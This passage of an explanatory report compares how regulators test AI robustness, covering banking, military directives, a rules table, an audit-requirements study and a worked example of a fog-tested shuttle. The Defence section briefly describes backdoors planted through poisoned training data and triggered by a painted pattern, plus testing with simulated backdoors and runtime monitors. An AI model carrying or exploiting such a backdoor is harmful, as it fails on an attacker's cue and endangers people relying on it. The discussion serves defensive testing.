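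The Bank initially replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks from AI and would consider the recommendation. The FCA has generally preferred to apply its existing rules to AI rather than write new ones. UK supervisors already expect banks that calculate capital with their own models to test and independently validate those models, including any that use AI. But a bank can't tell from validating its own models whether they would fail at the same time as its competitors' models. Only a regulator can test for that, which is the best argument for the committee's proposal.

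### Defence

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A central testing office evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a review for the US Air Force, quotes the directive's aim as "sufficient confidence" that developers have minimised the probability and consequences of failure. The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence.

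According to the review, an enemy who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail only when a particular trigger appears, such as a pattern painted on a vehicle. Testers can't try every possible trigger, so the National Academies suggest that they simulate a backdoor attack, make the model fail, and check whether a runtime monitor detects the failure. They also recommend red teams to look for new attacks. Such requirements need enough people to carry them out, and in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its central testing office by about half.

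### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Extreme conditions tested? | Who chooses them? | Pass mark? | Results published? | Explained to users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (testing duties start in December 2027) | Faults and attacks, but no set list | Provider | Provider sets it in advance | Partly, for listed uses | Limits of the system; outputs where applicable |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Yes | Manufacturer | Manufacturer sets it | No | Mainly to prevent misuse |
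| UN Regulation 157 (binding where countries apply it) | Yes, set types of emergency | Testing organisation sets the details | Yes | No | System status and requests to take over |
| EASA (guidance and proposed specifications) | Yes | Applicant, subject to EASA's review | For the aircraft as a whole | No | Yes, in a form suited to the user |
| FDA (draft guidance, not binding) | Mainly different patients, clinics and equipment | Manufacturer | Manufacturer proposes it | Partly, in summaries | Performance and known limits |
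| UK Treasury Committee (proposal) | Yes, an AI-driven market shock | Regulators | None proposed | Not settled | Not covered |
| US Directive 3000.09 (military policy) | Yes, including enemy action | Military testers | No figure | Partly; much is secret | Operators need an understandable interface |

### Auditing the claim "robust to fog"

Where a rule leaves the test to the developer, someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 44 requirements for such audits in 2026. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them, which 128 people who work on AI then rated. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81% expressed agreement, and at least three-quarters of the respondents agreed with 41 of the 43 requirements. The 44th, on components from outside suppliers, was added because of two respondents' comments, so nobody has rated it.

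This support is weaker than it sounds. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited replied, and those who did may care more about audits than most. It is also easy to agree that an audit should be independent, well documented and affordable. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

The requirements are still useful for finding the gaps in a vague claim. Suppose a company states that its driverless shuttle is "robust to fog". Meteorologists use the word for any visibility below 1 kilometre, and define visibility V roughly as the distance at which 5% of the light from an object remains. The share of an object's contrast that remains at distance d is then about

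0.05^(d/V).

The shuttle travels at 10 metres per second, reacts in half a second and slows by 4 metres per second every second. It therefore covers 5 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking, so it needs 17.5 metres to stop. At that distance, a pedestrian keeps 95% of their contrast if visibility is 1 kilometre, 35% if it is 50 metres and only 7% if it is 20 metres. All three conditions are fog, but a test in the first would show almost nothing about how the shuttle performs in the third.

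The auditor would therefore replace the claim with one that someone can check.

| What the audit has to settle | Possible answer for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| System | Camera, pedestrian detector and brakes |
| Conditions | Daytime fog with visibility between 50 metres and 1 kilometre |
| Acceptance criterion | Detects a pedestrian at least 17.5 metres away in 99% of encounters |
| Test data | Adults, children and wheelchair users, in real as well as simulated fog |
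| Check on the whole system | Repeat some of the detector's failures on a test track to see whether the shuttle stops |
| Outside suppliers | Whether the camera maker can change its software without notice |
| Trade-offs | Accuracy in clear weather before and after training on foggy pictures |
| Exclusions | Night, thicker fog, and water on the lens |
| When to repeat the audit | After a new camera, model or route |

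The acceptance criterion now comes from the stopping distance, which provides the link between the car and its AI component that Nolte and colleagues found missing. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the 99% figure takes about 300 encounters without a miss, in fog representative of the shuttle's route.

The result also depends on whether the test covers the whole shuttle or only its detector. If the shuttle slows to 5 metres per second in thick fog, it needs only about 5.6 metres to stop. At that distance, a pedestrian keeps 43% of their contrast even when visibility is 20 metres. A shuttle with a mediocre detector that slows down could therefore be safer than one with a better detector that doesn't, even though it would rank lower in an audit of the detectors alone.

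### Fixed tests or the developer's own

A fixed test gives every developer the same conditions and pass mark, so buyers can compare results and a regulator can enforce the pass mark without arguing over what is appropriate. Two experts with the same measurements should agree on whether a car failed under UN Regulation 157, but they could disagree about whether 95% accuracy in fog is enough under the AI Act. Owotogbe and colleagues support standard metrics for this reason, and the Treasury Committee's proposal would also put regulators in charge of the test.

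The opposing argument is that no single test suits every use. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, identifies the AI Act's broad scope as a central challenge because high-risk systems use many techniques for many purposes. A test with fog, for example, is pointless for a credit model. Even within one field, a generic test can mislead, as when simple changes in brightness and contrast understated the effect of a new X-ray scanner. EASA and the FDA both leave much of the choice to the applicant. Owotogbe and colleagues also require tests to fit the field, so they want both comparable metrics and tailored conditions.

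Supporters of tailored tests add that they are harder to game, because developers can't train for a test that nobody has published. A repair to the Go program KataGo stopped the original attack but not new ones, which shows the danger of relying on a known test. The National Academies expect attacks on military AI to change quickly, which would soon make a fixed test list out of date. But a developer that writes its own test can cheat more easily by choosing mild conditions, so tailored tests are harder to game only if someone other than the developer controls them.

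UN Regulation 157 divides the work better, because it sets the pass mark and lets an outside tester choose the details. The same approach could work for the shuttle. A regulator would require companies to measure fog by visibility in metres and to derive the detection distance from the stopping distance. The company would list the conditions on its route, since it knows them best, and an independent tester would choose the scenes and keep them secret until the test. This would cost more than a checklist, and the regulator would need staff who could tell when a company had left a dangerous condition off its list.
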